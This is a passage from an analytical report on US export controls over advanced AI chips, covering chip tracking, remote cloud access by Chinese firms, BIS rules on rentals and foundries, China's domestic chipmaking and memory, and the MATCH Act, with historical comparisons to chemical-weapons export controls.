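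Nvidia resisted the idea for a long time. It objected publicly that chips should have no "backdoors", hidden means of access that hackers might also find. It also had a commercial reason to worry, because Beijing's suspicions about the H20 had already put off Chinese buyers. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, replies that the bill contains no remote off switch and gives the government no live feed of locations. Companies would hold the data and alert the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The security worry deserves more debate than Congress has given it. R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) that attaching the Act to the defence bill has inhibited that debate.

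The claim that tracking cannot work is less well supported. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's staff had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* had already explained that the chips contain the necessary communications hardware and would need only an update to their built-in software.

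On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, its own location-checking tool, but it gave no starting date. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, whereas Megaspeed alone imported 136,000. According to Voltgrid News, the tool relies on signed reports that work only on the Blackwell and Rubin generations, so it would not cover older chips such as the H100.

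### Who follows up the alerts

Any of these systems would send leads to BIS, which is short of staff to pursue them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained. Staff shortages also threaten to slow the licensing of lawful chip exports, according to a Bloomberg article summarised in CSET's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026). BIS's enforcement budget is roughly $55 million a year and has to cover fermenters and every other controlled product as well as chips. Even if all of it went to chips, it would come to less than $3 for each of the 20 million or so H100 equivalents that the leading designers have sold. Many of those chips never left the United States and need no checking, but an H100 sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

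Automatic checks would save BIS some travel but give it more cases to sort. Suppose that timing checks covered a million chips abroad and that each week one chip in a thousand failed to respond for an innocent reason, such as a repair. That would produce 1,000 false alarms a week, or 52,000 a year, mixed in with the real diversions. Under the Chip Security Act, exporters would sort the cases first because they would hold the data. This would save BIS a lot of work, but it would depend on companies being willing to suspect their own customers. Huang told the Senate that no company could stop smuggling alone and that industry and government would have to work together.

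## Use without possession: rented chips and hired foundries

Remote access is the use of controlled equipment that stays in another country, as when a Chinese company rents chips in a Malaysian data centre. Location checks do not help in this case, because the chips stay at the location declared in the export papers. Leakage usually involves lying to an exporter or a customs officer, but with remote access the named buyer is the real buyer, and the barred company receives only the results of the calculations.

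Chinese companies probably obtained more computing power by renting chips abroad than by smuggling them. ChinaTalk estimates that they rented about a million H100e abroad, about 50% more than Epoch AI's estimate of everything smuggled by the end of 2025. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes some of the customers, whose arrangements were neither secret nor illegal. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used around 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train systems for finance and science. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia.

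### Why a shipping control misses a rental

A Malaysian company that buys servers for its own data centre in Malaysia can truthfully answer every question a licensing officer might ask. When a customer in Shanghai later logs in to use them, no item moves and nobody has a reason to apply for a licence.

In January 2009, BIS issued an opinion that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, and it confirmed that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. That made sense when cloud customers mostly wanted storage and business software. By 2022 they could rent the chips that BIS had just forbidden them to buy, but BIS left the opinion in place for four more years.

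Tan points out that BIS could have acted sooner by attaching conditions on renting to its chip export licences, but it never did. This may have been deliberate, since renting kept Chinese companies paying American suppliers, gave Washington some view of what they were doing, and left it a restriction to impose later. Congress was also slow. The House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but the bill stalled in the Senate, and the House has since passed a revised version. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains that the bill would let BIS regulate remote access in its own right, as it does exports and re-exports.

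### Did chemical programmes use other people's equipment?

Chemical companies often pay another firm to make a product in that firm's reactors. A government without suitable reactors could, in principle, do the same. Iraq came close when it imported about 95% of its precursors, because foreign plants then did much of the chemistry that its own could not. But the chemicals still had to reach Iraq, so customs officers at Kennedy Airport could impound a shipment. Export controls on chemicals therefore cover much of what controls on reactors miss.

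Ordering the finished weapon abroad would be harder still. A contractor could hardly mistake a nerve agent for a pesticide ingredient, and since 1997 the Chemical Weapons Convention has required its members to criminalize such work. Iran apparently did send Libya filled mustard gas shells, but that was a transfer between governments, and the shells still had to be physically transported.

Testing is a closer match. Suppose a government pays a foreign company to measure how the government's shells burst. The government uses the company's instruments and test range without importing either, and receives a report. A list of controlled machines would not cover this, although the Australia Group's controls on technical assistance might. Since 1990, a German who knowingly took part would have been committing a crime. However, a test report only helps a government improve a weapon. The government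 still has to make the agent, fill the shells and store them.

A customer who trains a model in a rented data centre abroad can download the weights and run them on whatever chips it has at home, or leave them where they are and send in questions. Physical possession of the chips still matters for a few uses, such as autonomous weapons and split-second battlefield decisions, but Tan thinks cloud access is more than enough for training leading models and analysing intelligence. Unlike a chemical weapon, a model does not have to be delivered to the battlefield, and it does not spoil in storage as Iraq's agents did. A customer who has downloaded the weights keeps them even if the rental contract is cancelled.

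However, a customer who rents is easier to cut off than one who buys. When governments refused Iraq new fermenters in 1988, it took old ones from a veterinary laboratory, and licensing officers had no way to recall those. Rented chips stay in a country whose companies usually want more American technology, so a government that acts late can still end access to chips already in use.

### The rule of November 2026

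BIS tried to control the remote use of chips with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November. The rule made the licence for the chips depend on who will use them remotely, but did not declare renting to be an export.

Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre anywhere outside the United States that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the American list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by not asking. BIS expects sellers, foundries and data centres to look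 into their customers' direct and indirect owners. It will consider licence applications case by case.

If a Thai operator buys 2,000 H100s for local customers and a year later leases them all to a Chinese internet company, the operator needs a licence before the lease begins, even though nobody needed one for that reason at the time of the sale. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to an owner who had no part in the original export. A server maker cannot avoid the requirement by building the chips into a foreign product, because BIS did not allow the usual exception for goods with a small share of American content.

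Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence, a deadline that AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) calculates as 17 February 2027. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions", a threat that matters most to operators who need Nvidia's next generation of chips. BIS also made claims about the legality of earlier rentals that Morrison Foerster calls "contestable", so operators cannot be sure their old contracts are safe.

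Commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products a shop shows or which videos appear next, are exempt. BIS says they do not pose the same threat. The exemption leaves much of the ordinary business of Chinese retailers and social media companies unaffected, but it depends on how the customer uses the chips, and the same H100 can rank videos or train a language model. Cloud providers generally say they do not monitor their customers' work, though Tan notes that they are technically able to.

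A separate part of the rule deals with smuggling. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. BIS can add more countries, and said it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion. It listed import restrictions among the possible penalties.

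According to BIS, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and the bureau issued it at their direction. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

### How much computing the limit allows

A "significant volume" means more than 12,000,000 TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit works out at

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s.

So 757 H100s stay under the limit, and the 758th takes the total to 12,000,656. That is about 95 servers, since each usually holds eight H100s. A B200 has about two and a half times the computing power of an H100, so roughly 300 B200s would reach the limit. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells total more than seven times the limit, and Tencent's 15,000 B200s total nearly fifty times the limit.

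BIS counts data centres together if their operator networks them to share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. Without that clause, an operator could have avoided the rule by serving one large tenant from several smaller buildings. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. It also expects disputes over how sites should be counted together.

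The limit is low for a rule about training. The Diffusion Rule had set its threshold for controlling model weights at 10^26 training operations. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 757 of them would need more than four years to reach that figure, even running nonstop at full speed. Tan thought INF Tech's much larger cluster was big enough to fine-tune a leading model (adjust it with some further training) but far too small to train a new one. BIS has therefore caught many customers who could not have built a leading model with the chips they rented.

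A limit per data centre hampers running finished models less than training them, because the chips that answer users' questions do not all have to be in one place. AIAIAI.FYI reports SemiAnalysis's view that Chinese laboratories may move their training to China and keep using chips abroad to answer users. If so, the rule would push the most demanding work onto the smuggled, licensed and Chinese-made chips inside China.

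### Foundries for hire

A Chinese designer cannot buy ASML's best lithography machines, but it can also use them without possessing them, by sending a design file to TSMC, which prints the chips on them. Unlike a rented data centre, a foundry has to ship a physical product, and officials can stop a box of chips as they can stop a drum of precursor. But it is hard for officials to know whose chips are in the box and what they will be used for.

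American rules had barred TSMC from making Huawei's chips without a licence since 2020, but Huawei got them anyway. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found TSMC-made silicon in Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor. The silicon was traced to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied having any business with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

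Gregory Allen of CSIS later reported that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. An Ascend 910B has about a third of an H100's processing power. If every die had become a working processor, which is unlikely, this one foundry customer's order would have equalled around 650,000 H100e, about as much as Epoch AI's estimate for all the chips smuggled into China over two years.

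BIS responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which required a foundry to presume that any advanced logic chip was a controlled data-centre chip unless it could show otherwise. The presumption did not apply to designers the US government had approved, such as Nvidia, AMD and Apple. For other designers, the foundry or an approved packaging company, which mounts the finished silicon and connects it to memory, could rebut the presumption by checking the chip, for example by confirming that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The H100 has 80 billion, and a difference that large is hard to hide from the company that assembles the chip.

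The November 2026 rule removed most of those options for designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips, and for companies with parents there. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report, says TSMC responded by telling staff to halt affected orders on its 16-nanometre and more advanced processes unless the customer obtained an American licence. Chinese designers can generally still use the much older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, but without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. The approved list includes Taiwanese firms such as MediaTek but no mainland Chinese companies. TSMC will also check parent companies, major shareholders and shipping routes more closely, including for orders from subsidiaries in Europe or Japan.

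One of Reuters' sources said some Chinese designers of AI chips were still using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November, though Reuters could not establish under what arrangement. McGuire sees the change as restoring restrictions that the Biden administration wrote and its successor did not fully enforce. If he is right, the 2025 rule may have failed partly because of weak enforcement. Either way, BIS now judges the designer rather than the chip, much as officials who license fermenters have always judged the buyer.

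The controls also hurt companies in other countries. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports concern in South Korea about Samsung's foundry and the country's packaging firms, which had used the approved-packager route to handle orders from third countries quickly. Samsung has also suspended some shipments to Chinese customers. Whether the halted orders can be filled now depends on what China's own foundries can make.

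### Can anyone enforce it?

A data centre operator has to find out who ultimately owns its customer. Tan expects shell companies, disguised internet addresses and work spread over several sites to make that hard. Cloud companies would do most of the vetting, and they lose revenue each time they find a problem. BIS would have to check their vetting with a small enforcement budget.

Large customers are easier to notice than small ones. A tenant like Tencent needs thousands of servers, a contract that may run for five to seven years, and lenders who ask questions. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, a cluster at the limit draws roughly one megawatt, while a big data centre may draw a hundred. Tan had suggested saving the closest licensing scrutiny for clusters large enough to train frontier models. BIS chose a limit that will bring in many more cases, and the overworked agency may end up examining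 a mid-sized start-up as closely as Alibaba.

The rule also doesn't cover sales to companies in the United States, which are not exports even if the buyer's parent is Chinese. McGuire notes that Aivres, the American affiliate of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur, can buy AI chips without a licence. Nanos and colleagues add that a Chinese company may lawfully build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. Tan thinks Chinese firms have preferred other countries because American agencies can monitor them more easily in the United States. Now that the foreign route is narrower, some may accept the closer monitoring. The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap too, but in December Nanos and colleagues still listed it as upcoming legislation.

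### The price for suppliers and allies

Nvidia argues for selling weakened chips to China on the grounds that customers who build on American hardware stay with it, and the same argument applies to renting. Tan adds that if the paperwork becomes a burden, foreign data centres may turn to Chinese chips, and perhaps later to Chinese technical standards. This is a reasonable worry for the 2030s, but for now Chinese suppliers have too few AI chips to export many, so an operator in Johor who gives up Nvidia has little to replace it with.

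The immediate losses are easier to see. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries, that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and that banks have paused loans. The Megaspeed scandal broke in the same month and probably frightened some lenders by itself, so the rule may not account for all of this.

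Tan also argues that cutting off cloud access now uses up a threat that Washington can carry out only once and might need more later, and that it may provoke Beijing. When the United States extended its controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets. The two sides then agreed to a one-year truce. China has already warned of retaliation over the new rule.

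Supporters answer that a ban on buying a chip makes little sense if the same company can rent it. Representative Mike Lawler, who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, calls cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the controls. Supporters also argue that closing the rental market should make an offer of licensed H200s more useful in bargaining, because the offer has little appeal to a company that can rent faster Blackwells overseas. That seems right for Chinese companies, but Beijing has been holding back H200 imports to help its own chipmakers and may be content to see rentals end.

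### Singapore's answer

Garekar (2026) wrote in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the crackdown could "snuff out" South-East Asia's data centre boom. Tan had put that market at more than $30 billion by 2030, with a good part of its capacity already reserved for Chinese customers. Ang (2026) reported in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* that Thailand's vice-minister for commerce responded that the country did not want to be a transshipment hub and would look more closely at data centres, while Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule.

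Singapore's reputation was most at risk, because Megaspeed has its headquarters there. Its ministries said they did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws. AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026) reports that on 24 November Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to facilitate American checks on how companies were using the chips, but said that Singapore was not there to enforce other countries' export controls. The offer is useful to BIS, whose officials need the host government's consent to visit a site, but the Americans and the operators would still have to find hidden Chinese owners themselves.

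Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised Singapore's cooperation on 1 December and said that "trustworthy entities" would keep their access to American technology. The two governments had agreed in mid-November to follow up on arrangements for such access. Singapore's companies presumably want something like the exemption that their American competitors already have. An American firm can bring advanced chips into its Singapore data centre if it files regular reports, while a Singaporean firm has to apply for a licence.

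## Substitution by home production: precursors then, chips and chipmaking tools now

When TSMC tightened its limits on orders from Chinese chip designers in November 2026, the designers could turn to another foreign foundry or to a Chinese one. Export-control officials call it foreign availability when another seller outside the barred state offers a comparable product, and home production is when the barred state makes the product itself. Governments can deal with foreign availability by bringing the other seller's government into the controls, as the United States did when Japan and the Netherlands began to restrict chipmaking tools in 2023. They have no comparable answer to home production. Once a state makes enough of a product at good quality, controls on that product stop mattering, and outsiders can control only the machines and parts used to make it.

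Western governments began requiring export licenses for precursors in 1984, and Iraq began building its own precursor plants the same year. The Australia Group did not control production equipment until seven years later, in 1991. BIS imposed controls on AI chips and the tools for making them on the same day in October 2022, so China has had to replace both at once.

### From design to packaging

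Making an AI chip takes five kinds of work, and China is much better at some of them than at others.

| Stage | What happens | Where China stands |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers lay out billions of transistors with specialised software. | Strong designers, who have long relied on American design software |
| Lithography | A machine projects the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. | The weakest stage. Foundries depend on imported ASML machines. |
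| Etching and deposition | Other machines cut away exposed material and add thin new layers. The wafer moves between these machines and lithography dozens of times. | Chinese tools are close to the best, but there are too few of them. |
| Memory | A separate factory makes memory chips and stacks them into high-bandwidth memory (HBM). | Plenty of ordinary memory, but no HBM in volume |
| Packaging | A company mounts the processor and its memory side by side on a common base. | Capable firms, and probably not the main obstacle |

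The gap between the second and third rows matters most for export controls. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* judges that Chinese etching and deposition tools are at or near the standard that advanced chips require, though they may be slower and Chinese firms could not immediately replace every foreign machine. It judges that China lacks comparable technical ability in lithography.

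### Why the best lithography machine is so hard to copy

Lithography machines differ mainly in the wavelength of their light, and a shorter wavelength prints finer lines. The better deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres. The best of these, immersion machines, put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. A foundry without EUV can still print small features by splitting the pattern for one layer over several exposures, which is how SMIC makes Huawei's AI chips. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment.

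To make EUV light, ASML's machine fires a laser at tens of thousands of drops of molten tin every second and turns each one into glowing plasma. Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors. Each mirror loses about 30% of it. After ten mirrors, only about 3% (0.7¹⁰) is left to print with, so the source has to be very powerful, and it also has to run day and night in a factory.

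In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype EUV light source that it said used 90% Chinese parts. Li's *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (2026) reports that the prototype produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production. ASML's commercial machines use sources of several hundred watts, and the light source is only one part of the machine. According to Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026), experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in South Korea, thinks the announcements may be partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are futile.

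A chemical reaction vessel is much easier to copy than an EUV machine. A firm can buy a corrosion-resistant vessel, cut it open and hire metalworkers to reproduce it, and engineering companies on several continents already know how to build them. Chinese engineers could not start by buying an EUV machine and taking it apart, because ASML has never shipped one to China, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. Much of the skill needed to build EUV machines is tacit, and some of it belongs to ASML's suppliers, such as the German firm Zeiss, which makes the mirrors.

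Even a bad copy of a chemical vessel is useful. Libya made mustard gas at Rabta with equipment that German intelligence thought was badly corroded. A lithography machine, by contrast, produces unusable chips if it misplaces its pattern by a few nanometres.

### Older machines, imported and home-built

SMIC therefore makes its advanced chips on DUV machines, most of which came from ASML. The Netherlands has restricted exports of some of these machines since 2023, but China has kept buying others in large quantities. Manufacturing Dive, a trade news site, reports that Chinese customers accounted for about 30% of ASML's €32.7 billion in sales in 2025. That is nearly €10 billion for older machines and their upkeep, since China cannot buy ASML's best ones.

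China has also begun to build its own chipmaking tools. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, reported in July that the immersion DUV programme had moved from prototypes towards limited commercial use. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts the target at five machines a year, compared with the 130 that ASML makes, and adds that a Chinese EUV prototype has not yet made any chips. Chinese production will presumably speed up, but there is reason to wait for results from the factories. Ahn recalled that China announced a DUV machine some years ago, and he has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

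### How many AI chips China makes

Worse tools also lower the yield, which is the share of chips on a wafer that work. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), an article from Epoch AI, cites reports that SMIC's yield at 7 nanometres was below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC. At 50%, SMIC has to process 1.8 times as many wafers as TSMC for the same number of good chips. SMIC also needs more exposures for each wafer, so the extra wafers take up even more time on the machines that it finds hardest to replace.

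Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B processors in 2024 and aimed to make 400,000 of the 910B and the newer 910C in 2025. The 910B has about 38% of an H100's processing power and the 910C about 76%. The 2024 output was therefore equivalent to about 76,000 H100s, and the 2025 target to between 152,000 and 304,000, depending on the mix. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers supplied China with the equivalent of 480,000 H100s in 2025. If these figures are roughly right, China got more computing power from smuggling that year than from its leading chipmaker.

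TSMC unknowingly made more than two million dies for Huawei, so some of Huawei's chips were not home production. ChinaTalk estimated China's total at 2.8 million H100e, of which about 900,000 remain after subtracting the chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, bought legally or obtained from smugglers. Most of that remainder is presumably Chinese designs. If every TSMC die had ended up in a working processor, at about 38% of an H100 per die, those dies would account for about 760,000 of the 900,000. The true share is certainly lower, but TSMC probably made a good part of what looks like Chinese substitution, and it has now closed that route.

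Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 of its 910C chips, which together have the processing power of about 128 of Nvidia's B200s. This works if a customer has enough electricity and Huawei has enough chips. But Huawei needs about three times as many processors as it would with B200s for the same amount of computing, and each one needs memory.

### Memory

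SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all HBM, and BIS has restricted its sale to China since December 2024. China's main candidate to replace them is CXMT, which already makes ordinary memory on a large scale. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reported that CXMT had put its fifth generation of such memory into mass production in September.

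HBM is harder because manufacturers must stack memory chips and join them with thousands of vertical connections, and one bad layer can ruin the stack. If each of eight layers has a 95% chance of being sound, only 0.95⁸, or 66%, of the stacks will work. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, found that in late November no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name but had not named the manufacturer. The memory might come from a small Chinese production line or from foreign stock, and the two would have very different implications for 2027.

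The Russian news site CNews (2026) reported in September that Chinese companies had raised the prices of new AI chips by up to 50%, and attributed the increase to the rapidly rising cost of memory from the world's main manufacturers. Chinese chip designers would be less exposed to that cost if they could buy enough memory at home.

Memory therefore looks like the tighter limit on Chinese AI chips at the end of 2026. SMIC can make processors in volume, though wastefully, while no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume. Lithography will probably be the longer-lasting limit, because CXMT is extending its existing memory business, while a Chinese EUV machine needs several new industries.

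### Who sells chips in China

Before the controls, Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips. Jensen Huang, who then ran the company, said in May 2025 that its share had fallen to 50%. By June 2026 Huawei and another Chinese designer, Cambricon, were set to dominate the market for AI servers (Deng 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*). That autumn Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said its Ascend chips now outsold Nvidia's in China, though Huawei admitted that Nvidia's share was hard to measure (ServerNews 2026, *Глава Huawei*).

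Chinese chipmakers' lead in official sales doesn't mean that Chinese companies mostly use their chips, because the sales figures leave out smuggled chips and the ones that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia or Japan. On ChinaTalk's numbers, foreign chips still made up about two-thirds of the computing power available to Chinese companies. Blablová and Rahman found that more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips to answer users and save their Nvidia chips for training.

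Nvidia's decline in China began with American controls, but Beijing's resistance to the H20 and H200 now sustains it.

### Whether controls speed up self-reliance

Critics say the controls fund China's chip industry. A Chinese internet company that would have bought from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, and Huawei spends the money on a better chip. Nvidia and ITIF, an American technology think tank, have made this case for years. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, made a similar argument about chipmaking tools in October 2026, saying that limits on sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own faster, according to Stanciuc. Nvidia and ASML would gain from looser rules, so their predictions need outside support, though the mechanism is plausible.

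The critics are probably closest to right about software. Developers program Nvidia's chips with its CUDA software, which has been refined for more than fifteen years. Huawei introduced its equivalent, CANN, in 2019, and developers often call it unstable and badly documented. Few companies would use CANN and help Huawei find its bugs if they could buy Nvidia chips freely. Because they cannot, Huawei has sent engineers to Baidu and Tencent to move their programs to CANN, and the software improves with each customer.

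Defenders of the controls reply that China had chosen self-reliance before the controls began. In 2017 a government plan for AI named hardware as one of the country's weak points, and heavy public investment in chips followed. On this view, the controls gave China more reason to pursue an existing policy but made it harder to carry out by cutting off chipmaking tools. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calls tighter tool controls critical to protecting "U.S. and allied dominance in advanced chipmaking", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*.

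Blablová and Rahman argued in July 2025 that China would remain at least one generation behind in hardware unless the controls eroded or China solved several problems in record time. They wrote that Chinese chips were closing the gap, with Western chips about ten times as fast in 2018 and about three times as fast in 2025. But their figures for Huawei and Nvidia suggest that the gap stopped narrowing after the controls.

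| Year | Nvidia's leading chip (trillion 16-bit operations a second) | Huawei's leading chip | Huawei as a share of Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | A100: 312 | Ascend 910A: 256 | 82% |
| 2022 | H100: 989 | Ascend 910B: 376 | 38% |
| 2024 | B200: 2,250 | Ascend 910C: 752 | 33% |

Huawei came closest in 2020, when BIS stopped foreign foundries from making its chips. It has fallen behind since, even though it had more reason than ever to catch up. The comparison covers only one chip from each company and leaves out price, on which Huawei did better. Critics can also fairly say that new industries take a decade to build and that the first years of any embargo show mainly the losses.

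Comparing goods gives better evidence of whether controls cause substitution. Chinese firms have advanced fastest in etching, deposition and ordinary memory, and least in EUV lithography, which they have never been able to import. If controls caused substitution, these firms should have advanced fastest where the controls were strictest. The pattern suggests that the difficulty of making a good matters more than the incentive to replace imports, but governments also choose to control the hardest goods, so the comparison cannot completely separate the two effects.

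Large Chinese internet companies bought thousands of Nvidia's H200 chips once Beijing let some in, so they evidently had not come to prefer Chinese chips. Even if Washington dropped its controls, Beijing could still protect Huawei by refusing imports, so ending the controls might not win back the market that Nvidia says it is losing because of them.

Two further facts would do much to settle the dispute. The first is how many finished processors China makes each year with SMIC's dies and Chinese memory, a count that would exclude TSMC's dies and foreign stock. The second is whether customers outside China buy Huawei's chips when they could buy Nvidia's. This is hard to observe because Washington treats the use of Huawei's AI chips anywhere as a possible breach of its export rules. According to Ma, Huawei has brought forward its next processor, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early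 2027, but the release date does not show how many chips Huawei can make.

### Dutch and Japanese controls

The United States cannot cut off the supply of chipmaking tools by itself. ASML is Dutch, and CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon among the other main targets of tighter rules. The Dutch and Japanese governments have restricted sales of advanced tools since 2023, but their rules still differ from American rules, most importantly on servicing.

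The American toolmakers KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials are not allowed to service machines in China's advanced chip factories. ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron are, even machines they could no longer sell there. The two companies keep engineers at the factories full time to calibrate the machines and replace worn parts. ChinaTalk reports that some experts think the tools would stop working within a year without this help. A ban on servicing would therefore affect machines that China already owns, whereas suppliers had no similar way to affect the fermenters that Iraq moved to Al Hakam.

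ChinaTalk doubts that the factories would stop. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their service engineers in China, and Chinese factories could employ the same people at higher pay. Spare parts would be the harder problem. DUV machines regularly need new lasers, for example, though a Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might supply them. But if the imported lithography machines did fail, ChinaTalk thinks advanced chipmaking in China could stop for some years.

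### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress want to remove the differences by law through the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bipartisan bill from April 2026. Its Senate sponsors are targeting "chokepoint" tools that China and other adversaries cannot build themselves (Office of Senator Andy Kim, *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act*, 2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up, would give American officials 90 days to list the key chokepoint tools and China's advanced chip factories. They would have to consider whether any country of concern makes a given tool in high volume and as well as the market leader does. China's own DUV machines, at five a year, would fall far short of this test for home production. Officials would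 also have to ask allies immediately to adopt matching controls.

If an ally had not adopted matching controls within 240 days, with one possible extension of up to 60, the Commerce Department would have to act against that ally's tools. It could claim jurisdiction over any foreign machine with American content, or restrict the American parts that go into it. It would also require a licence for servicing in the listed factories. Once an ally had adopted matching controls, Washington could lift its own for that country's exports. The act would expire after five years, so ChinaTalk goes too far in suggesting that it would make the controls almost impossible to change.

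The bill has changed under pressure. An earlier House draft, *MATCH Act* (2026), gave officials only 150 days. The news report *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* says that applications to service machines would no longer face a policy of denial. The committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April. According to American Compass, a conservative think tank, the Senate included a stronger version in its amendment to the annual defence bill, and Stanciuc still described a 150-day deadline in November.

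The Dutch government calls such measures "unacceptable between partners". *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" on 2 December. The outlet belongs to China's ruling party and has an interest in the dispute, but the European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had made a similar objection two days earlier, saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". The Australia Group has always worked by agreement. In April, China's government adopted regulations that let it take countermeasures against foreign laws of this kind, so ASML could face penalties from one side for obeying the other.

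According to ChinaTalk, the Reagan administration tried in 1982 to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments ordered the companies to carry on, and the administration gave way within months. The parallel is imperfect because the Dutch and Japanese governments already accept much of the American case on chips and have been negotiating over it for years.

The bill's prospects became less certain in early December. Tim Scott had backed the chip measures in the defence bill, but *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 8 December 2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the MATCH Act was too broad to pass unchanged and likely to slip into the new year if Congress could not amend it in time. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was travelling to Washington to argue against it.

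## Substitution by better methods: doing more with fewer chips

The MATCH Act would limit the chipmaking machines that China can buy, but a developer short of chips can learn to train models with fewer. AI companies keep finding better ways to choose training data, design models and run the training, and each improvement raises algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing. If a three-month training run needed 60,000 chips with last year's methods and needs 10,000 with this year's, the developer has replaced 50,000 chips with knowledge, without importing anything.

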